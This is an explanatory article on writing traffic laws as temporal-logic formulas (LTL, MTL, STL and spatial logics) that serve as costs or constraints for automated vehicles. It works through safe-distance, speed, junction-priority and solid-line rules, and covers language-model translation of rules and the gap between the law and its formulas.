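# Traffic rules written in temporal logic as costs for driving agents

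## What it means to use a traffic rule as a cost

Traffic laws are written for human drivers and for the judges who may have to decide whether a driver broke them. An automated vehicle needs the same rules in a form that a computer can check. Researchers therefore rewrite individual rules as formulas in temporal logic, a family of logics for describing how things change over time. A program can then determine whether the vehicle followed each rule on a recorded or simulated drive, and often how far it was from doing so if it didn't. Engineers use these measurements to check vehicles and to choose between possible manoeuvres. They also use them to train driving agents, treating each violation as a cost that training aims to reduce.

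### A car behind a parked van

An automated car on a two-lane road with a solid centre line stops behind a delivery van that blocks most of its lane. The oncoming lane looks empty within sensor range. The passenger wants to arrive, but the car can only pass the van by crossing the line. Both waiting and crossing carry risk, since another driver may hit the stopped car from behind, and the oncoming lane may hold a vehicle that the sensors have not yet detected.

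The law here depends on the country. Under the German road traffic regulation (StVO), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a driver may not cross a solid line even partly, and the clause containing this ban lists no exception for passing a parked vehicle. The same entry forbids parking where less than three metres of lane would remain between the vehicle and the line, so the van may well have been parked illegally. In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross double white lines, even if the nearer one is solid, when this is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. A car that stayed behind the van in Britain even when the road was clear would be following a stricter rule than the real one. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) presented experts with a similar case involving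 solid double yellow lines, a cyclist at half the car's speed, an empty opposite lane and a passenger with an important meeting.

Getting from the legal text to a trained agent takes several steps, and people can make mistakes at each one. First, someone restates the law in exact natural language, with its conditions and exceptions. This restatement is called the concretized rule, for example "no part of the ego vehicle (the vehicle being judged) may lie beyond the solid centre line". A logician then turns it into a formula, here "at all times, the ego vehicle is not across the solid line". A British version of the formula would have to include the exception for stationary vehicles. Finally, a monitor, a program that reads the states of the traffic one after another, reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided.

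A yes-or-no check doesn't distinguish between a car that touches the line for a second and one that drives two hundred metres on the wrong side. Developers add a violation score, which is zero when the vehicle keeps the rule and grows as the breach gets worse. They also need to rank the rules by priority, because avoiding an oncoming motorcyclist matters more than staying off the line. A rulebook is a set of scored rules with such a ranking, which may leave the order of some rules undecided. During training, the score serves as a cost to the agent. Testers then put the trained agent behind vans it did not meet in training, with and without oncoming traffic. They also have to test the formula itself, because an agent can perfectly satisfy a bad formula.

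Treating a traffic rule as a cost rather than a ban lets a planner break the rule when the alternatives are worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives crossing a line to avoid an obstacle as an example of the "lesser evil" that real driving sometimes forces on a vehicle. Some planners do use bans. The same survey describes a system that looks up the applicable regulations and removes every manoeuvre that would break them, so in a no-passing zone it disables lane changes for overtaking. A car with this filter would stay behind the German van until the van left.

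Treating a rule as a cost also creates a difficulty that a ban does not. Once violation and progress along the route are both numbers in one decision, there is an exchange rate between them, which is the amount of progress for which the agent would accept one unit of violation. A lawyer may fairly object that the road code does not let drivers cross the line in exchange for progress. The developer's best answer is probably that any agent that sometimes crosses and sometimes waits already behaves as if it had such a rate, and that it is better to know the number.

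### Reading a formula

The speed limit is the easiest rule for learning the notation. A trace is the sequence of states of the ego vehicle and the traffic around it, for instance one state per second. A predicate is a statement about a state that is either true or false. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues define a predicate for the posted limit that is true when the vehicle's speed is at most the lowest limit of all the lane segments it occupies. A car that straddles two lanes with different limits must therefore obey the lower one. Their full speed rule adds three predicates, which require the vehicle to be able to stop within its field of view, to respect the maximum speed for its type, and to be slow enough to reach an upcoming lower limit without abrupt braking.

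In front of these predicates stands the operator G, "always": the condition must hold in every state up to the end of the trace. F, "eventually", needs only one present or future state in which the condition holds. O, "once in the past", does the same for earlier states. An interval under the operator limits how far it looks. The following formula uses all three. It is an illustration and does not come from any road code:

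$$G\big(\text{speeding} \Rightarrow O_{[0,3]}(\text{limit drops}) \wedge F_{[0,3]}(\neg\,\text{speeding})\big)$$

At all times, if the ego vehicle is above the limit, then the limit must have dropped at some moment in the last three seconds, and the vehicle must be back within the limit at some moment in the next three. So the driver gets a short period of grace. Here is a trace on which to try it, with speeds in km/h:

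| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Speed | 50 | 50 | 48 | 42 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 33 |

The plain rule "always within the limit" fails at seconds 3, 4 and 7. The formula with the grace period holds at seconds 3 and 4, because the limit dropped at second 3 and the car had slowed to 30 by second 5. It fails at second 7, because the drop was four seconds earlier. An onboard monitor could not have known at second 3 whether the car would slow down in time, so it should have reported "undecided" until second 5. Real rules also use grace periods. In the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues, an "once in the past" operator gives the ego vehicle three seconds to restore its gap after another car cuts in.

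Three logics dominate this work, and they differ in how they treat time and numbers. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), explains that in linear temporal logic (LTL) only the order of events matters. LTL can express that the car slows down until a pedestrian has reached the pavement, but it has no clock, so it can't directly express "within three seconds". With a fixed sampling rate one can count steps instead, but this is clumsy. Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts time limits on the operators, as in the formula above.

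Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and it works directly on real-valued signals such as speed. The speed rule becomes $G_{[0,T]}(v(t) < v_{\max})$, where $T$ is the length of the scenario. If a program first reduces each state to true or false, 33 km/h and 90 km/h in a 30 zone look the same. STL keeps the margin, and its standard score, robustness, would rate the plain speed rule on the trace in the table at −12, the margin at the worst moment. Mehdipour and colleagues say that MTL also has a quantitative reading, so this does not fully separate the two logics. In their review, STL was still the preferred logic for rules of the road, and its quantitative reading was one of its main advantages.

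### From a formula to a cost

A driving agent that learns by trial and error has a policy, a function from what it observes to what it does. Much of this research uses small driving simulators such as highway-env, which appears in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026). The agent observes its own position and speed and those of the four closest vehicles ahead. It can steer left, steer right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The simulator's original reward, the number that the agent learns to maximize, has one term for speed and one for collisions. This reward doesn't discourage tailgating that causes no collision, or crossing a solid line on an empty road. The paper adds formulas for such driving behaviour, including one that is true whenever any of the four vehicles ahead is too close.

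A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks a rule. The alternative is to keep the two apart, in what is known as a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $r$ for the reward and $c_i$ for the cost of breaking rule $i$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

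$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The agent must maximize its expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted cost of each of the $m$ rules at or below its budget $d_i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count less.

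If the budget for the solid line is zero and costs are never negative, the policy must have zero probability of crossing the line, so the car waits behind the van. If the budget is larger, the best policy breaks the rule wherever doing so gains the most reward. That may be when passing the van or when passing a slow cyclist before a blind bend, and the constraint treats the two alike unless their scores differ. The budget also limits only an average, so a policy that drives correctly on most trips and very badly on a few can meet it.

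Because of discounting, a budget of this kind is not a limit on violations per trip. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions per second, a violation ten seconds ahead counts for about 37 percent as much as the same violation now. The budgets also do not rank the rules by priority. If no policy can meet every budget, the problem has no solution, and somebody has to decide which rule to relax.

Rules about the past also require the state to include some history. Under the formula with the grace period, a car at 34 km/h complies one second after the limit drops but violates the rule four seconds after it. If the state contains only position and speed, it can be identical at those two moments even though the costs differ, which breaks the Markov assumption. The developer therefore has to add the time since the limit dropped to the state.

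### Judging, planning and training

The same formula can serve three purposes, and an error in it does different damage in each.

When someone judges a finished drive, the whole trace is available and the monitor's output cannot change it. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from a drone dataset of ordinary traffic on German motorways. Only about 37 percent obeyed every rule evaluated, and about 63 percent kept the safe distance. Either drivers break the law very often, or the formulas with their chosen thresholds are stricter than the law in practice. An analyst can check the recordings to find out which, and can still correct any wrong verdict that a wrong formula produced.

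A planner applies the formula to drives that have not happened yet. It generates candidate trajectories for the next few seconds, predicts what other traffic will do, and compares the candidates. Mehdipour and colleagues describe including rules either as constraints that a trajectory must satisfy or as weighted robustness values that the planner adds to its other objectives. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks its rules instead, and places both kinds of lane line above the speed rules, so in one scenario its planner stops the car rather than change lanes. In another, it crosses a solid line to overtake a car from the shoulder. When a double-parked car leaves enough room, the planner passes it without leaving the lane or breaking any rule, so the van problem depends largely on how wide the van is. If the formula in a planner is wrong, engineers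 can edit it, and the planner uses the new version for its next decision.

Mistakes in the formula are harder to correct when it is used for training. The formula shapes the policy over many simulated drives and may then be absent from the vehicle, unless a monitor runs alongside, so an engineer who finds a mistake has to train the policy again. The learning algorithm also searches for behaviour with high reward and low cost, so if the formula overlooks some kind of bad driving that saves time, the algorithm is likely to find it. This problem is weaker or absent in the other two uses. For example, if a developer encodes the British exception for a "stationary vehicle ahead" but forgets "provided the road is clear", the solid-line cost no longer discourages pulling out in front of oncoming traffic, and only the collision term does.

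### Origins and motives

The idea of writing law as a program is older than automated driving. Maierhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 article that wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program as one of the first examples. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff formalized rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to address liability after a collision. Many countries base their national codes on this treaty, but it is less concrete than those codes, so exact formulas are hard to derive from it. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues used a theorem prover to give vague legal concepts such as "maintaining safe distance" an exact meaning, and generated monitoring code from the result. Larger national rule sets followed in 2020. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* worked from the German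 code and its exceptions, such as those to the duty to keep right, and Maierhofer's group combined that code with the Vienna Convention and court decisions. More recently, *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such formulas in training, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) used them in a planner that compares violations of the most important rule first.

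These researchers most readily cite liability as their motive, since manufacturers do not want to answer for accidents caused by rule violations. Maierhofer and colleagues add that legislators leave traffic rules imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene and so allows an exact check. They seem right about the recording, but a court might not accept the check, because a satisfied formula shows only that the vehicle obeyed its developers' reading of the law. *No More Traffic Tickets*, by Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, argues that compliance is fully controllable unless other road users break the rules. A van that leaves too little room beside a solid line commits such a breach.

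Approval is another reason. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* lists "legal certification standards" among the things that rule compliance must satisfy, but this is a motive, not evidence that an authority accepts temporal-logic formulas as proof. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how or to what extent automated vehicles should follow such specifications.

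The case for consistent testing is stronger, because it needs no agreement from a court or a regulator. Maierhofer's formulas can be applied to a trajectory from any planner, so two manufacturers' systems can be given the same check. Without a shared check, gaps can go unnoticed until somebody drives on a road that exposes them. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) tested a BMW's lane-change system on a four-lane country road and found that it would change lanes across a double solid centre line.

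## Translating a traffic law into a temporal-logic formula

Section 4(1) of the German road code requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely, even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. A program cannot check this rule as written, because the rule gives no distance in metres and does not say what happens when a third car squeezes into the gap. Maierhofer and colleagues turned it into a formula, R_G1, in four steps.

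### From the statute to a concretized rule

The first step, extraction, is to collect everything the law says on the point. The only sources cited for R_G1 are § 4(1) and the matching article of the Vienna Convention. Other rules also need court decisions and legal commentaries, because the statute leaves some of its words undefined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* gives two examples. The code allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court has set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks. The paper uses the same figure for cars because its authors found no separate one. The code also doesn't define overtaking. German courts count only the passing, so a driver who passes and then stays in the left lane has overtaken, whereas earlier researchers had also included the lane change and the return.

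The next step, concretization, combines these sources into a single text. Maierhofer and colleagues keep this step separate so that lawyers can check the result without reading logic. One provision may produce several rules. For example, Section 4(1) also restricts when a driver may brake, and this restriction is a separate rule. Roughly, the concretized safe-distance rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane, so that it hits none of them even if one or several stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the distance too short, the ego vehicle must restore a safe distance within a fixed time $t_c$ from the start of the cut-in.

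A lawyer can immediately object to this text, for instance because $t_c$ does not appear in the statute, but would find it much harder to raise the same objection to a formula.

### Predicates and the formula

In the third step the authors define the predicates. Their map divides the road into short segments with a left and a right boundary, and joins consecutive segments into lanes. R_G1 needs four predicates, here with $e$ for the ego vehicle and $o$ for the other one:

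- **same lane**: $e$ and $o$ occupy at least one lane in common. A wheel over the line is enough.
- **in front**: the rear bumper of $o$ is further along the road than the front bumper of $e$. A car alongside is therefore not in front.
- **cut in**: $o$ occupies more than one lane, including the ego vehicle's, and is heading sideways towards it.
- **safe distance**: the gap between the bumpers is larger than a computed distance $d_{\text{safe}}$.

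The predicates are designed to be reused across rules. "Same lane" and "in front" also appear in the rules on unnecessary braking and on stopping. They also help define congestion, which exists when at least three vehicles ahead in the lane drive at 10 km/h or less. Raising the threshold to 30 km/h defines "slow-moving traffic", and raising it to 60 km/h defines a "vehicle queue".

The last step is to compose the formula:

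$$G\Big(\text{same lane}(e,o)\wedge\text{in front}(e,o)\wedge\neg\,O_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut in}(o,e)\wedge P(\neg\,\text{cut in}(o,e))\big)\Rightarrow\text{safe distance}(e,o)\Big)$$

The conditions to the left of the arrow determine when the duty applies. The other vehicle must be in the ego vehicle's lane and ahead of it, and it must not have started to cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds, with $t_c$ set to 3. If all three conditions hold, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from the other vehicle. A program evaluates the formula once for each vehicle within sensor range. If a car cuts in between the ego vehicle and a lorry, the grace period applies only to the distance from the car, and the ego vehicle must still keep its full safe distance from the lorry.

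The term with the operator $P$, "in the previous state", requires that the cut-in was not happening one state ago, so the three-second grace period starts when the cut-in begins. Without this term, any moment of cutting in during the last three seconds would count, and the grace period would run from the end of the manoeuvre. A driver who took six seconds to change lanes would then suspend the ego vehicle's duty for nine. The definition still has a weakness, because the grace period restarts if the other car straightens up for an instant while it is across the line, making "cut in" false and then true again. Noisy measurements of the car's heading could have the same effect.

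### Computing the safe distance

The formula depends on $d_{\text{safe}}$, which compares two stopping distances. The ego vehicle first travels on at its speed $v_e$ for the reaction time $t_d$ and then brakes at $b_e$. The vehicle ahead brakes at once, at $b_o$. The gap must be larger than the difference:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_e t_d + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

Maierhofer and colleagues set $b_e$ to 10 m/s², $b_o$ to 10.5 m/s² and $t_d$ to 0.3 seconds. With these values:

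| Ego speed (m/s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Reaction (m) | Ego braking (m) | Lead braking (m) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 9.0 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 11.1 |
| 35 | 25 | 10.5 | 61.3 | 29.8 | 42.0 |
| 28 | 30 | 8.4 | 39.2 | 42.9 | 4.7 |

At equal speeds the braking distances nearly cancel, so most of the 11.1 metres is the distance travelled during the reaction time $t_d$. This makes the result very sensitive to $t_d$. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* uses a reaction time of one second, which would require 32.1 metres with the same brakes. The calculation does not show whether a court would accept 11 metres at 108 km/h.

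The last row of the table shows how a driver can use the grace period. Suppose both vehicles drive at 30 m/s, and at second 10 the other car begins to cut in with its rear bumper 6 metres ahead. From second 10 to second 13, the short gap does not violate the formula. At second 14, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 11.1 metres if neither car has changed speed. If the ego vehicle has slowed to 28 m/s, it needs only 4.7 metres, and the gap is already larger than that. The ego vehicle can therefore comply by slowing slightly, without first opening a large gap.

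The distance formula depends on the assumption that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle. The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles come to rest, and if the lead vehicle brakes more weakly, the gap may be smallest while both are still moving. Suppose a developer entered 5 m/s² for a heavy lorry ahead, with the ego vehicle at 35 m/s and the lorry at 25 m/s. The formula would give a safe distance of about 9 metres, but the ego vehicle would gain more than 16 metres on the lorry before their speeds matched. From that distance, it would hit the lorry even though the predicate was true just before the lorry braked.

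### Intersections: signs, turning and right of way

Positions and speeds are enough to evaluate R_G1 on a motorway, but the duty to give way at a junction also depends on signs, lights and where both vehicles are going. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff applied the same four steps to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. This required more legal research. For the rule that traffic from the right goes first, they cite the statute and four court decisions.

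They express right of way as a number that depends on the sign a vehicle faces and the direction in which it will turn:

| Sign facing the vehicle | Turning left | Straight on | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road (306) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| None, or "traffic from the right has priority" (102) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way (205) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop (206) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (720), right turn on red | – | – | 0 |

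The vehicle with the higher number has priority. A car going straight along the priority road scores 5, so it passes before a car at a give-way sign, which scores 2. If an extra plate shows that the priority road bends left, turning left scores 5 and going straight scores 4. When two vehicles have equal numbers and no traffic light is active, the vehicle on the right goes first. A separate rule requires a vehicle turning left to yield to oncoming traffic unless the signs give the turning vehicle priority.

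The priority rules all require that if the other vehicle has priority, the ego vehicle must either stay off the intersection or not endanger it. The formalization defines the legal term "endanger" using the area where the two vehicles' paths overlap. While the ego vehicle is in this area, the other vehicle must not have to brake because of it and must not arrive within the next second. While the other vehicle is in the area, the ego vehicle must not enter within the next half second. The other vehicle counts as having to brake if it decelerates at 1 m/s² or more with the ego vehicle no more than 15 metres ahead.

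The stop-sign rule shows how operators combine:

$$G\Big(\text{passing line}\wedge\text{stop sign}\wedge\neg\,\text{traffic light}\Rightarrow O\big(G_{[0,3]}(\text{line ahead}\wedge\text{standing})\big)\Big)$$

Before the ego vehicle passes the stop line, it must have stood still for three seconds with the line at most one metre ahead. A car breaks this rule if it rolls slowly over the line without stopping, or if it stops for three seconds but two metres too early.

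The traffic-light rule shows how a formula can differ from its concretized text. In the text, the ego vehicle may not cross on yellow if it can stop before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². The formula uses the operator "since" to apply this ban only if stopping has been possible ever since the light was last not yellow. Under the usual definition of "since", that period includes the present moment, so the ban would no longer apply at the line to a driver who could have stopped but kept up speed until stopping was impossible. The formula therefore seems to permit a crossing that the text forbids, and a lawyer who had approved the text would not notice the difference.

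The turning predicates also require information from the future, because whether another vehicle counts as oncoming depends on where it goes later. Its path is known in a finished recording, but a car on the road would have to predict it. The formalized rules also assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers.

### Which logic to use

Most of the legal content of R_G1 is in its predicates, and the distance arithmetic would be the same in any logic. It therefore makes sense to compare two formalizations of a rule by their predicates first. The logic determines how the formula can refer to time and which tools can process it.

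LTL is enough for rules without time limits. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* splits each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. It negates every exception in the traffic code and adds it to the premise. Passing on the right is illegal in general, but legal in dense traffic, on acceleration lanes, on lanes that diverge from the carriageway, and in built-up areas except on motorways. The premise therefore becomes "not on an acceleration lane, and not on a diverging lane, and not in dense traffic, and (not in a built-up area, or on a motorway)". Without the brackets, the ban would apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic, because "and" normally binds more tightly than "or". The conclusion describes the forbidden sequence, in which a car is behind another, then to its right, then in front.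 The software library Spot converts such formulas into automata, simple machines that read a trace state by state.

LTL is a poor fit for R_G1 because of the rule's three-second limit. Logics with no notion of time are worse because, as Maierhofer and colleagues note in their intersection paper, users have to encode time inside the predicates. In MTL, the limit appears in the formula, where a reviewer can see and question it. This is a good reason to prefer MTL for rules with grace periods or minimum stopping times.

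Some rules can be written the same way in MTL and STL. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a system that predicts violations before they happen, includes a typical example. Once the light is green and nothing blocks the way, the vehicle must start within 100 time units: $G((\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\wedge\varphi_3)\Rightarrow F_{[0,100]}\,\varphi_4)$. STL is more useful when the predicates compare numbers, such as a gap and a safe distance, because the difference can then become a cost. It helps less with right of way, since a vehicle either has priority or doesn't, and any margin would be invented. The choice of logic can also be changed later, as in *ProbGuard*, which translates its STL rules into a branching-time logic because its system needs probabilities over many possible futures.

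Machine-checked proofs can be added to any of these logics. Rizaldi and co-authors used one to prove their safe-distance predicate correct, then used the predicate in an LTL rule for overtaking. The author of such a proof must state every assumption, including the one about the brakes of the vehicle ahead, so these proofs are most valuable for predicates that involve physics. They can't show that the assumptions agree with the law, and experts have to write everything by hand.

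Spatial logics begin from a different complaint. British Rule 171 requires a driver at a stop sign to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. In LTL, "safe gap" is just a name, and some other program has to decide whether there is one. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, build the gap inside the formula. They use a "chop" operator, written $\frown$, which divides the road ahead into adjacent stretches:

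$$\langle(\text{re}(E)\wedge\neg cs)\frown(\text{free}\wedge\neg cs)\frown(\text{free}\wedge \ell\ge \text{size}_E\wedge cs)\rangle$$

Here $\text{re}(E)$ is the space that car $E$ occupies, $cs$ means "on the crossing" and $\ell$ is the length of a stretch. From left to right, the formula describes the car before the junction, then some free road, then a free stretch on the junction at least as long as the car. It has the advantage that a reader can compare it with a sketch of the scene, but the model simplifies the scene heavily. A pedestrian is a fixed point on the lane that is either present or absent, and the formula for the gap leaves out the speed of approaching traffic. The logic also has no operators for time. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, therefore place the spatial formulas in timed automata, diagrams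 of states with clocks, where a car may move from "at the junction" to "on the junction" only if the formula holds. They plan to run several such automata together to find rules that conflict, such as the duty to stop at red and the green arrow that permits a right turn.

For a training cost, STL is probably the best choice for speed and distance rules, and MTL for priority rules. A spatial logic makes more sense for verifying a controller for junctions in a simplified model.

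### Translation by language models

Translating each rule takes lawyers and logicians a lot of work, and legislators keep changing the rules. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) tested whether a language model could write the MTL formula. The prompt contains an instruction, a list of the permitted operators with their meanings, and two worked examples. Each example has a rule in English, a step-by-step derivation and the finished formula. The derivation breaks the rule into clauses, assigns a predicate to each and joins them. *TR2MTL* also gave the model a list of allowed predicates, because otherwise it would write "overtake" in one answer and "overtaking" in the next. A parser checked the grammar of the output. The model translated each rule five times, and *TR2MTL* kept the most frequent answer.

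The test set had 50 rules with reference formulas, drawn mainly from the German code and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4 translated 72.91 percent correctly with the step-by-step examples and 43.75 percent without them. In the paper's text, GPT-3.5 is the most accurate model, but in its table GPT-3.5 scored 66.66 percent. Three open models scored between 23 and 50 percent with the step-by-step examples. These percentages fit a test on 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two in the prompt, which would mean that GPT-4 got 35 right and 13 wrong with the examples.

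GPT-4's formulas were all grammatical MTL. Most of its errors were wrong logical connectives, such as "and" for "or" or a misplaced implication, followed by wrong predicates. A formula with a wrong connective raises no error when it runs, but it gives wrong verdicts. The model also relied on the form of its examples. When the prompt showed formulas of the shape $G(A\vee B)\vee C$, it did badly on rules of the shape $G(A\vee B)\wedge C$.

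The accuracy figure also somewhat overstates how well the method works, since people had already done part of the concretization. The German code requires a speed at which the driver stays in constant control, and before the test the authors replaced such phrases with something definite, like a speed below a maximum limit. These rules differ on an icy road, where a driver can lose control while staying below the limit. The reference formulas may contain errors too. One of the two examples in the prompt is the rule that a driver must signal for $t$ seconds before overtaking. Its formula is $G(\text{overtake}\Rightarrow P_{[0,t]}\,\text{turn signal})$, where $P$, as the paper defines it, requires the signal only at some moment in the last $t$ seconds, so a single blink would satisfy the formula.

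In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, so their output has no temporal operators. They tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts derived from the solid white line, in the courts' own wording. Their prompt has the model list who does what under which conditions, describe the traffic scene that the rule leaves implicit, and then write the code. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane, the model has to add that the road has two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. This prompt produced 15 correct translations. Prompts with 19 examples but no such stages produced 12 from ordinary English and 11 from a simplified, regular English. A lead of three on 20 rules is weak evidence, though describing the scene first is sensible. The sample translation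 is correct but covers only overtaking a vehicle that is driving in the same lane, so a planner stuck behind a parked van would need a different rule.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, focus on extraction, the first of the four steps. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to label each one with the traffic situations it applies to. Without training, the model found nearly all the right labels, but only about a fifth of the labels it assigned were correct. For example, it would attach "intersection" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights. After training, about three quarters were correct, and it still found 95 percent of the right ones. The system then writes driving requirements as text, which the researchers score by how closely the wording or meaning resembles a reference text. This score can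 be high even when a number is wrong or an exception is missing, so it isn't comparable with the share of correct formulas in the other two studies.

None of the three studies used one of the strongest models of 2026, and newer models may well do better. The published results support using a language model to draft formulas. Manas and colleagues recommend this, arguing that editing a formula is easier than writing one. Zin and colleagues want to do without human help, but five of their twenty translations were wrong, and someone still has to find those errors.

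## What the formula leaves out of the law

A traffic law and its formula differ even after a careful reader has corrected errors such as a wrong connective, because a formula needs details that the law doesn't give. Vague standards become numerical thresholds, and open-ended exceptions become a finite list. The formula also omits the rule's purpose and the discretion of a police officer or judge to decide that a breach doesn't matter.

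### Vague standards become thresholds

The German road code requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic, the visibility and the weather. It also forbids them to drive so slowly, without good reason, that they hold up other traffic. In the motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, such standards depend on parameters that the user sets:

| Standard | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
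| Impeding the traffic flow | 15 m/s below the permitted or suggested speed | Where there is no speed limit, a car at 77 km/h breaks the rule and a car at 79 km/h does not |
| Braking abruptly | 2 m/s² | Without a vehicle ahead, any harder braking counts as unnecessary |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "only slightly higher speed" | 5.55 m/s | 19 km/h faster is legal, 21 km/h faster is not |
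| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | 7.0 m | On a narrower road, every driver must use the rightmost lane |

A court might accept an unsecured load as a good reason for driving at 77 km/h. But the formula counts slow driving as a violation unless another slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane or a lower limit applies to the vehicle.

The formula leaves out even more of the legal requirement to drive at an appropriate speed. To cover bad weather, Maierhofer and colleagues rely on the field-of-view part of their speed rule and on the safe-distance rule. For their evaluation, however, they set the field of view to 200 metres and the resulting limit to 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. These values are harmless for drone recordings made in clear weather, but if they were copied into a vehicle, the speed rule would permit 180 km/h in fog.

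The safe-distance rule doesn't make up for this. If rain halves the braking power of both vehicles, the required gap at 108 km/h rises only from 11.1 to 13.3 metres, because the two braking distances still nearly cancel.

### Eleven metres at 108 km/h

German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. This rule of thumb is not in the road code, but the German schedule of fines is based on it. Above 80 km/h, fines start when the gap is less than half that distance, here 27 metres. Above 100 km/h, a gap of less than three tenths of it, here 16.2 metres, brings a one-month driving ban. A human driver who kept exactly the 11.1 metres that the formula requires could therefore be banned from driving for a month.

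The formula's short reaction time, which suits a machine, and its strong braking for the ego vehicle explain the difference. With both vehicles at 108 km/h and the braking of the vehicle ahead left at 10.5 m/s², other values give these distances:

| Reaction time (s) | Ego braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 32.1 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 43.4 |
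| 1.7 | 10 | 53.1 |

With the published braking values, the formula gives the distance at which fines begin if the reaction time is about 0.8 seconds, and the rule-of-thumb distance if it is about 1.7 seconds.

Neither number is the single correct translation of "far enough to stop safely". If an automated car does react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 10 m/s², it can stop behind the vehicle ahead from 11.1 metres, which is all the road code literally requires. But the fines depend on speed and distance, not on how quickly the driver reacts. The margin is also thin, because the same car would need twice the gap if slightly worn tyres limited its braking to 8 m/s². A developer who wants to avoid fines should set the reaction time to at least 0.8 seconds for steady following, and anyone who applies the formula to human drivers should not use 0.3 seconds.

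### Open-ended exceptions become a list

The German code forbids a driver with others behind to brake hard without a compelling reason. It doesn't list the reasons. Maierhofer and colleagues had to, and their concretized rule names three situations in which braking is acceptable:

- there is no vehicle ahead and the braking stays below the threshold
- there is an obstacle ahead and the ego vehicle does not brake much harder than it does
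- the safe distance to the vehicle ahead is already too short

The formula treats all other braking as unnecessary, so a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² for a deer on an empty motorway breaks the rule. The text mentions an "obstacle", but the predicate checks only for vehicles.

A list can still capture much of traffic law. In the Netherlands, for example, drivers must keep as far to the right as possible. Another article lifts this duty in motorway traffic jams, and a police officer's instructions take precedence over both. A programmer can rank the three provisions by priority or write the exceptions into the rule, so that drivers must keep right unless there is a jam or an officer indicates otherwise. Most Dutch traffic rules are this concrete because road users have to coordinate quickly.

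The general provision that forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic is hard to write as a formula, because nobody can list in advance all the situations to which it applies. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when obeying that rule would be dangerous. Dutch court decisions on accident liability are of little help, because they are too few and depend too much on the details of each case to train a reliable classifier.

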